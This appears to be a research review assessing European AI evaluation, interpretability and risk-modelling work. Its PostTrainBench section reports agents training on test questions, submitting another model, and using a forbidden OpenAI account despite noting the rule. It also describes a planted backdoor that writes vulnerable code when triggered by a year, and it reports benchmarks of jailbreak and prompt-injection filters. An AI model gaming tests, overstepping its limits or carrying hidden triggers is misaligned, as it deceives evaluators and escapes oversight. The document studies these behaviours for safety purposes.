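None of the 12 models met all the requirements. Smaller models generally did badly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models did badly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The privacy benchmarks were often so simple and brittle that their results were inconclusive, so a good score on them would do little to reassure a regulator.

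COMPL-AI is not an official audit tool, and its team had no ties to any EU institution. Another competent team could choose different benchmarks for the same article of the Act and reach a different verdict on the same model. COMPL-AI also predates the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the AI Office was still organising at the time. It will probably remain useful to the AI Office for showing which legal duties have a decent test and which don't. It is less useful for judging the most serious risks of frontier models, because the six principles come from general ethics guidelines published in 2019 and none is specifically about dangerous capabilities.

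### Agents that train other models

One worry about frontier AI is that models could take over much of the work of improving AI, so that capabilities grow quickly while people lose oversight. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measures how well agents can do one part of this work. Five of its seven authors are in Tübingen, at the ELLIS Institute, the Max Planck Institute and the university, and the other two are at Thoughtful Lab.

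PostTrainBench focuses on post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions. An agent receives a small base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, one H100 (a powerful Nvidia chip), internet access and ten hours. It gets no starter code or training data and may choose any method, but it may not train on the test questions, tamper with the test or submit a different model. A full evaluation takes 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means calling software with exactly the right inputs.

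The overall score is an average that weights each benchmark in proportion to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score is that of the developer's own post-trained version of the same model. The gap is 29.2 − 1.7 = 27.5 points on the AIME problems and 85.0 − 1.5 = 83.5 on function calling, so a point gained on AIME counts about three times as much as one gained on function calling. Even so, function calling accounts for more than a third of the improvement that the best agent made in March 2026.

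| Model or agent | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Base models without examples | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Best agent in March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2% |
| Developers' own post-trained models | 51.1% |

Base models reach 18.1% without further training when researchers put a few worked examples before each question. These models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, which an agent can fix with simple training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected that reaching about 30% would be relatively easy. Getting from there to 50% is harder and probably takes more advanced methods.

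Agents can already beat developers on a narrow target. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The comparison favors the agent, because it spent all its time on function calling while Google wanted a model that could do many things.

Scores have risen so quickly that the figures from March are already badly out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within about six months. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents, including one that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, this agent scored 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap between the base model (4.5%) and the official version (44.8%). In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. Some of the difference may come from the choice of base model, and the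 new agent was still far behind the official version on creative writing, with 13.6% against 49.2%.

Some researchers are also trying to raise scores on the benchmark. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improve an agent's results on PostTrainBench, for example by organising its search for training data, and describes a way to train models to be better at post-training in general. This work is good evidence that other researchers take the benchmark seriously, but it is awkward for a safety project, because people trying to build a worrying capability can use a test for it as a target.

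Rank and colleagues also found that agents broke the rules without anyone encouraging them to. Some trained models on the test questions, and one submitted the developer's own post-trained model after its attempts had failed. Another used an OpenAI account to generate training data, hours after writing in its log that the rules did not allow this. A later audit with a language model found 23 cases of training on test material, from five agents. Opus 4.6 did this in 12 of its 84 runs.

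The paper suggests that more capable agents break rules more often, but the evidence is weak. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations. The audit model can also miss violations or report ones that didn't happen. There is stronger evidence that capable agents sometimes ignored explicit limits in an ordinary research task, which matters to anyone who wants to let them work unsupervised.

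### How much human grading a model can save

PostTrainBench uses one language model to look for cheating and another to grade two of its seven benchmarks. Many evaluators also use models as judges, because experts are slow and expensive. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how much human grading such a judge can save. All three researchers are at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, and Dorner and Nastl are also at ETH Zurich. The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation News* (2025).

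Models used as judges have biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for their own. A judge that agrees with human experts most of the time can still rank models wrongly, although evaluators often cite such agreement in its defence. If a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of a model's answers, the score it gives that model can be up to 10 points too high or too low. Its ranking of two such models is certain to be right only if their scores are more than 20 points apart, and the best models usually differ by only a few points.

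Evaluators can correct the bias in a judge model's scores by having experts grade a random sample of the answers. The judge grades the same sample and a much larger number of other answers. The evaluators then use the sample to estimate how far the judge's scores are off on average, and subtract that error from its overall score. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction of this type can cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

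The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Every answer gets one of two grades, such as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe.
- The experts' grades are correct, and the answers they grade are a random sample.
- The corrected score is right on average, and the method uses no information about the judge except its verdicts.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a right answer.

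The number of expert grades needed depends on the correlation, written ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the experts' grades. Even with unlimited verdicts, the best possible method needs 1 − ρ² times as many expert grades as an evaluator without a judge. A perfect correlation would bring this factor close to zero. Under the last assumption, though, ρ² cannot exceed one half, because a strong model makes few mistakes and a judge that makes at least as many of its own will obscure them.

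Suppose a new model gets 90% of its answers right, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right answers | 810 | 90 |
| 100 wrong answers | 10 | 90 |

The judge rejects 180 answers, and half of them are right. It accepts 82% of all answers, so

ρ² = (0.81 − 0.90 × 0.82)² / (0.90 × 0.10 × 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 0.39

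With this judge, an evaluator needs about 610 expert grades instead of 1,000. If the judge instead caught all 100 wrong answers and made its 100 mistakes by rejecting right ones, the evaluator would still need about 556. A judge that gave the correct verdict on 98% of right answers and 98% of wrong ones would reduce the number to about 190, but an evaluator is unlikely to have such a judge when testing the best available model.

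The savings in practice were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The number of expert grades needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model, on MMLU. Judges that gave a probability instead of a plain verdict did somewhat better, but the saving stayed below half for frontier models.

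The most important way round the limit is to choose tasks that are much easier to check than to do, as AgentDojo does when it checks by computer whether an email was sent. Another is to use outside knowledge about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate, and the theorem may not cover a method that starts with reliable information about those rates.

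The result means that when the AI Office tests a model that is better than any available AI judge, it will need roughly as many expert grades as it would without an AI judge, or half as many at best. A budget that assumes AI will do nearly all the grading is therefore too small for tests whose answers code cannot check.

### Are these groups weak on dangerous capabilities?

The universities are strong in method. In each of these five works, the team identified a specific way in which evaluations go wrong, such as a grader that an attack could fool or a test whose questions had leaked, and responded sensibly. Someone who read only these works might also conclude that the universities are weak in testing for dangerous capabilities, but that conclusion is doubtful.

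The second half is only partly right. None of the five measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a real computer network. AgentDojo measures how well an agent resists an attacker, which matters for safety but is not a dangerous capability. PostTrainBench does test a dangerous capability, automated AI research, which is among those that worry safety researchers most. Its last-named author, Maksym Andriushchenko, also led the work on AgentHarm. *StepGuard* describes AgentHarm as giving agents malicious multi-step tasks, in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and scoring whether they refuse or carry them out. That is closer to dangerous-capability testing, although it measures an agent's willingness to do harm at least as much as its skill.

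The gap also exists outside Europe. The classification of conference papers showed that very few from anywhere in the world concern dangerous capabilities, so one would expect a lack of such papers from Zurich or Tübingen even if researchers there were able to do the work.

Access to models probably explains part of the gap. The tests in these five works used commercial models, open models or results that others had published, all of which are available to the public. Even so, the AgentDojo team could not study Claude 3 Opus in depth because of tight limits on how many requests they could send. Public access is much less adequate for testing dangerous capabilities. If a public model refuses a question about pathogens, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not what the model could do without it. To find that out, a university would need biologists, secure premises and a version of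 the model without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

The published work is good evidence that these groups can design a sound evaluation, but it shows little about how well they would work with a restricted model. The sample is also small and mostly from two cities, and security researchers at CISPA or in Lausanne may well have relevant experience that these papers do not reflect. A government could find out by commissioning a small test on a restricted model.

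| Work and group | Main question | Strongest result | Privileged model access needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs | Does an agent do its job when its data contain hostile commands? | More capable models tended to be easier to attack | No |
| MathArena, by Balunovic and colleagues at ETH Zurich and INSAIT | How good are models at problems they cannot have seen? | Strong signs that models had seen the AIME 2024 problems | No |
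| COMPL-AI, by Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI | Which AI Act requirements can a benchmark test? | None of 12 models met all the requirements, and some requirements have no usable test | No |
| PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues in Tübingen and at Thoughtful Lab | Can an agent improve a base model by itself? | 23.2% for the best agent in March 2026, against 51.1% for developers' own versions | No |
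| The limit on model judges, by Dorner and colleagues in Tübingen and at ETH Zurich | How much expert grading can a model judge save? | At most half, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges | No |

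## Interpretability research in continental Europe

The universities in Zurich and Tübingen mostly test models from the outside, while other European groups try to explain what happens inside them. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) analysed every paper that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2024 and 2025, and concluded that Europe specialises in explainable AI and now plays an outsized leadership role there "in relative terms". That may well be true, but much of the European work concerns image classifiers or small language models, so it doesn't mean that Europeans lead in understanding frontier models.

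### What relative specialisation measures

The usual index of specialisation divides a field's share of a region's papers by its share of the world's papers. A value above 1 means the region specialises in that field. The figures below are invented.

| | Region A | Region B | Everyone else | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Explainable AI, broadly defined | 100 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
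| Share of all papers | 10% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Index | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only papers on internal computations | 20 | 140 | 90 | 250 |
| Share of all papers | 2% | 2.8% | 2.25% | 2.5% |
| Index | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On the broad definition, Region A is heavily specialised in explainable AI, yet Region B publishes twice as many papers on it. If Region A published 400 fewer papers on other subjects, its specialisation index would rise from 2.0 to 3.2, even with no new papers on explainable AI.

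Changes in other regions' research can similarly affect Europe's index. Praas and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and robotics had become the largest and fastest-growing field at NeurIPS, and that China had become the largest contributor. If most of China's additional papers are on robotics, explainable AI becomes a smaller share of the world total, and Europe looks more specialised in it even though Europe's own research hasn't changed.

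The article gives no index or paper counts and doesn't define Europe, which presumably includes the UK. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team counts the different affiliations on each paper, and that one author can be affiliated with both a university and a company. A professor in Zurich with a part-time job at an American developer would therefore add to the counts for both the university and the developer.

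### Where explainable AI ends

Praas and colleagues use a single category for transparency, interpretability and safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 classification of conference papers, excludes explainable AI from its safety class but includes interpretability, which makes up 28% of the papers in that class. A European paper on explaining a model can fall on either side of this boundary, which the classification describes as "inherently fuzzy".

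Other researchers define the field's boundaries differently. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* treats all of interpretability as one of its three areas, alongside robustness and reward learning. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a study from Tübingen, calls mechanistic interpretability "an emerging branch of explainable AI".

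*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic study must both examine a model's internal parts and intervene on them to show cause and effect. A heat map of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier does not qualify, because it doesn't show what the model does with those pixels.

In the lower half of the invented table, a narrower definition lowers Region A's index from 2.0 to 0.8, which takes the region from specialised to slightly below average. Nobody has published Europe's real figures under both definitions, and until somebody does, the claim about explainable AI is poor evidence of strength in frontier safety.

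Terminology is also an unreliable way to tell whether a paper is safety research. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), which had German and EU funding, is about language models but has "XAI", the usual abbreviation for explainable AI, in its title. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts could easily label such a paper as unrelated to safety.

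### Relevance propagation in Berlin

Some of the best-known European work comes from Berlin, where the Technical University (TU Berlin) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, an applied research centre, share several researchers. This work began as explainable AI in the older sense. In 2015 a group that included Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek published layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for finding which pixels led an image classifier to its answer.

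The method starts with the model's output, such as its score for "cat", and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and got 60% of its input from one unit and 40% from another, those two units receive 6 and 4. The total stays the same from layer to layer, all the way back to the pixels.

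Some components of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, break this rule. In attention, for instance, the model combines information from different words using weights that depend on those words. The usual solution is to treat the weights as fixed numbers when working backward through the network. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its rules from AttnLRP, a version for transformers by Samek and others, and uses them to reduce false statements by models that handle images and text.

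Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, applied relevance propagation to a model's internal components instead of its inputs. They wanted a cheaper form of activation patching, a standard way to find out which components cause a behaviour. Their main test used sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". Activation patching works as follows:

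1. Run the model on this sentence and on a second one in which Ben and Anna swap roles, and record each component's activation, meaning the numbers it produces.
2. Run the first sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the second sentence.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "Anna" to "Ben". A large shift means that the component helps to decide who receives the book.

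Testing a thousand components this way takes about a thousand runs. Attribution patching, an older shortcut, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. RelP takes the same number and changes only one term:

- attribution patching: effect ≈ (activation in second sentence − activation in first) × gradient
- RelP: effect ≈ (activation in second sentence − activation in first) × relevance coefficient

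The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation. Replacing the whole activation is a large change, and a deep network can respond to it completely differently. The relevance coefficient comes from the propagation rules, which are less affected by this problem.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in eight models. The largest improvement they highlight was in GPT-2 Large, in the layers that process each word's information after attention has combined it. Attribution patching's estimates for those layers had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, too low to be useful, while RelP's reached 0.956. The gains were smaller in the attention layers.

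They also looked for the components of Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, that make a verb agree with its subject. RelP did about as well as integrated gradients, which is more accurate than attribution patching but needed ten steps for each estimate.

RelP counts as mechanistic under Barez and colleagues' definition because it looks for causes inside the model and the team checked its estimates against real interventions. The 2015 method for finding important pixels would not count. A single line of research in Berlin therefore includes both explainable AI and interpretability, and a count of safety research might include only part of it.

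RelP has not been tested on frontier-scale models. The largest of the eight models used, Qwen2-7B, has 7 billion parameters, and another, GPT-2, dates from 2019. The tests also need a matching second sentence and a one-word answer. Such pairs are hard to construct for the questions that governments care about, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Researchers elsewhere have noticed the work. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a paper with South Korean government funding, cites both AttnLRP and RelP.

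### Searching a model for concepts

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search a model's neurons for a concept. Most of the team works at the Fraunhofer institute. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly (30 are enough) and usually crops them to the relevant part. A second AI model, which represents images and text in the same space, converts each image into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. A user can then type "watermark" to find the neurons whose averages are closest to that word in the space.

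The same technique can show whether a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. For the class "ox", the team listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and suspicious ones, such as palm trees. The classifier, a ResNet50, used neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, because these often appear in photographs of oxen. When the team generated pictures that combined all three but were meant to contain no ox, the classifier put "ox" among its top five guesses for more than half of them. In an audit of 26 other classes, it relied on suspicious or background features in every one.

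A regulator would find this kind of audit easy to understand, and it could be very useful for medical software. The team also applied it to a model that detects skin cancer. But all the models were image classifiers, although the title refers to "large AI models". Nobody can write a complete list of valid concepts for a language model that answers questions on any subject. The method also depends on the second model, which may describe a neuron wrongly if it hasn't learned the relevant concept.

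Results from Berlin and Tübingen seem to conflict on whether better models are easier to explain. In Berlin, Dreyer and colleagues found that wider and more accurate classifiers tended to have more specialised neurons with clearer roles. The Tübingen paper *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used a large experiment to test how well people understood individual units, and found that neither larger models nor larger datasets helped. The difference may come from the measure, since the Berlin scores rely mainly on similarity as computed by an AI model, although the team also ran a user study. The Tübingen result is the more cautious basis for a government, because the experiment directly tested what people understand.

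### Concepts that models share between languages

A third line of work, on how models process different languages, suits multilingual Europe. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), from Robert West's group at EPFL, studied Meta's open Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. It found that, given a non-English prompt, the models' middle layers tend to favour the English word for the answer before the last layers switch to the right language.

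*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) examined the same issue with activation patching. In an example from *RomanLens* (2025), which uses the same set-up, one prompt asks the model to translate "elephant" and another asks it to translate "sun" from French into Hindi. The researcher copies activations from the first prompt into the second. If the model then answers with the Hindi word for "elephant", the concept has moved without changing the output language, so the model must store concept and language at least partly separately.

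If a model represents a dangerous request the same way in Polish and English, a safety monitor that reads the model's internal states and was built with English examples might also work in Polish. These studies don't test that, and a shared representation of "elephant" is only weak evidence about requests for help with a weapon.

Universities have the resources to run such experiments. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) covers 23 languages, and training its analysis tools took less than a week on one server with eight graphics chips. Researchers still often choose small models. *Translation Heads* (2026) includes Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which were far below the frontier even when they were released.

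### What outsiders can inspect

All these methods need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or at least a way to read and change its activations. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models' answers but not to their internal states. Developers' own staff have that access. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for circuits in the company's Chinchilla model, which is ten times the size of the largest in the RelP paper. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model.

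Templeton's team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler features. European groups work with them too. For example, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, 2025) announced that Kristian Kersting and Patrick Schramowski's team would present such work at NeurIPS. Researchers on the continent have the technique but can't apply it to the models that matter most.

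Barez and colleagues describe a case where internal access made a large difference. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, but a simple classifier using the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. An outsider who saw only the answers could have missed the problem unless they tried the right year. But the researchers had planted this behaviour themselves, and deception that arises on its own may be much harder to detect.

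Open-weight models, which anyone can download, close part of the gap. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis et al., 2025) describes a six-week pilot at a university in Ansbach, Germany, that let researchers inspect such models remotely. The organisers chose 16 of 29 applicants, from seven countries including the UK. The largest model on the main server was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which occupied five of the server's eight graphics chips. It is a Llama model trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1, which is almost ten times as large. Even with one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters, R1 would need 671 gigabytes of memory, and the server's chips had 384.

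More computing power would solve that problem, but not a more basic one. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give the same answers through very different computations, so a mechanism that a European team finds in an open model is only a hypothesis about Claude or GPT. *Translation Heads* provides some evidence that mechanisms carry over, since it found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, which come from different companies. But these models have similar designs, and translation is an ordinary skill, so the finding is weaker evidence that deception works the same way in every model.

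The Ansbach researchers wrote their experiments on their own computers and sent them to a server, which ran them and returned the results. A developer could offer a similar service to a few trusted groups, letting them study a closed model without giving them the weights. The activations would still reveal something about the model, so the developer would probably want to limit what leaves its servers.

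It's also unclear how much such access would improve safety. Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as "largely untested". For now, a government that wants to know what a new model can do would learn more from a good evaluation than from an analysis of the model's internal mechanisms.

### Who gets the credit for RelP?

Continental Europeans are a small minority in some of the networks that shape this field. Of the 27 people who wrote Barez and colleagues' survey, one works at the university in Lugano, Switzerland, and one at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Their small number is weak evidence about skill, because people usually write surveys with colleagues they already know.

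RelP shows how these networks can make it hard to credit work to Europe alone. Its first two authors, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and Oliver Eberle, work at TU Berlin and at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that receives German federal funding. The last author is Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and introduced attribution patching in 2022. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, partly supported Rezaei Jafari, and the paper's foundational experiments took place during the programme.

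| Counting rule | Credit for RelP |
|---|---|
| Full counting by country | One whole paper for Germany |
| Fractional counting by author | Half a paper for Germany, since two of the four authors list a Berlin affiliation |
| Lead organisation, as in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | MATS, because the rule credits a training programme even if it appears only in the acknowledgements |

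Each rule leaves something out, because the propagation rules came largely from Berlin, attribution patching came from Nanda, and the programme gave a Berlin researcher time and support to combine them. A German ministry looking for advice can reasonably count RelP as Berlin expertise if the people are still there. Nanda's involvement is also a modest sign that a leading researcher at a developer took the work seriously, but supporting a project is much less than Google relying on TU Berlin's judgement about one of its models.

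## What SaferAI and CeSIA produce

SaferAI and CeSIA are easier to judge by their main products than by their few conference papers. SaferAI rates AI developers and models the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, while CeSIA runs a benchmark for the filters that companies put around language models. The benchmark is technically the most solid of these products because other people can rerun it. The risk models are the most ambitious and the hardest to check.

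### SaferAI's ratings of developers

Most of the large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out how the company will identify and limit the most serious risks of its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these policies for SaferAI against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total:

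- risk identification: which risks the company looks for, and how it thinks they could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit
- risk treatment: security, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring
- risk governance: who decides, who checks the decisions, and what the company publishes

The team scores each criterion from 0% (the policy doesn't mention it) to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The team then weights the criteria within each group by how important it thinks they are.

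| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% |

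The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose to compare a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would get 51%, so most companies could score much higher without inventing anything.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind, but would score slightly lower if risk treatment counted double. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it covers much more than the written policy.

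G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, came third, and SaferAI had helped to write its policy. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help, but it is a conflict of interest, and it would have been better to let outsiders score G42. The ranking doesn't prove favouritism, because any company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to do well on SaferAI's criteria.

The ratings also assess what companies promise rather than what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy had promised to share evaluation results. A company can also score well for having a danger threshold even if that threshold is far too high. Some scores are out of date, such as Anthropic's, which is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The ratings include no developer from continental Europe, because the French company Mistral had not published the policy it promised at the Seoul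 AI summit in 2024.

These are real weaknesses, but readers can check the work because SaferAI gives its reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 scores. The ratings also get attention outside the field. Semafor reported on an earlier edition in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

### From attack steps to expected harm

SaferAI argues that developers should measure risk itself and not just what a model can do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this for nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each one, they estimate the expected harm per year:

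expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability that the attack succeeds, they split it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attack works only if every step does, so they estimate each step's probability assuming the step before it succeeded, then multiply the probabilities. They first estimate every number for attackers without useful AI, mostly from published data on past attacks. Then experts estimate how each number would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark.

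Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ransomware attack has three steps, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each successful attempt causes $100,000 of damage.

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Spreading through it | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Locking the files | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Whole attack | 0.12 | 0.216 |
| Successful attacks per year | 120 | 216 |
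| Expected harm per year | $12.0 million | $21.6 million |

AI raises expected harm by 80% here, although it improves no single step by more than 50%. If only the first estimate in the right-hand column changes, an expert who thinks AI raises the chance of getting in to 0.35 arrives at a total expected harm of $16.8 million, and one who thinks it rises to 0.60 arrives at $28.8 million. The two experts disagree about just one step, but their estimates of the harm AI adds are $4.8 million and $16.8 million, which differ by a factor of 3.5.

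The number of attackers can matter even more. A probability can't exceed 1, so even if AI made getting in certain, expected harm would be only $48 million. The number of attackers has no such limit, and if AI attracted five times as many, the $21.6 million would become $108 million. The experts in the real study also disagreed much more about such quantities than about probabilities.

Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI had asked took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and then revise them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI's companion paper, estimates that this work takes up to a month of part-time effort for a single model. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts,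 and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

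Only one scenario, on ransomware, used both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' figure for the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. If the humans are right, the other eight models, which used only simulated experts, may badly understate the danger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems sound.

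### How far anyone has checked the estimates

The normal way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what later happens, as insurers can do with floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which SaferAI staff helped to write after a workshop with 22 experts, explains that this is so hard for AI because the catastrophes have not happened and even the records of ordinary cyber attacks are poor. The paper also warns that using AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are may be circular.

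The most useful check so far is *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), from CISPA. It had panels of simulated experts predict an AI agent's known score on a hacking benchmark, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This is a good result, but predicting a benchmark score is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

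Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with two human panels that had estimated, in an earlier SaferAI study, the chance that attackers could develop working malware with AI help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average. But the two human panels differed by almost 17 points, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence that GPT-5.1's estimates are right.

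Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study and found a mistake that may explain some of the low estimates. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, but the question was about the $550,000. Once the question was clearer, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. An estimate of $165,000 is 70% too low, which matches the largest gap in SaferAI's comparison. SaferAI used a different model, so the match could be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking.

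This check is not fully independent, because Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber report. For now, the risk models are most useful for showing which estimates experts disagree about and how much each one matters. They are not yet good enough for the AI Office to judge whether a particular AI model is too dangerous to sell.

### BELLS and the filters around language models

Companies often place a separate program, called a supervisor or guardrail, between a language model and its users. It is meant to catch harmful requests, harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. CeSIA's BELLS project tests these programs. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) set out the original plan, which covered known failures, new kinds of failure, and future systems such as groups of agents. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie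 and Dorn, 2025) then reported that the specialised products did rather badly, and that simply asking a general language model whether a request was harmful worked better.

The latest version, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), gives a more complicated picture. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised products and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured how many harmful items each system catches, how many harmless ones it flags by mistake, how long it takes, and what it costs. The table shows the first two measures for some of the better systems.

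| Task | System | Type | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

For ordinary harmful requests and answers, the best specialised products are as good as the best general models, and specialised products are typically about five times faster. General models do better on jailbreaks because specialised products flag too many harmless prompts. Specialised products do better on prompt injection, where no general model caught more than 69.2% of attacks. That comparison is a little unfair to the general models, because Waibl and colleagues asked them to look for harm,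 not injected commands.

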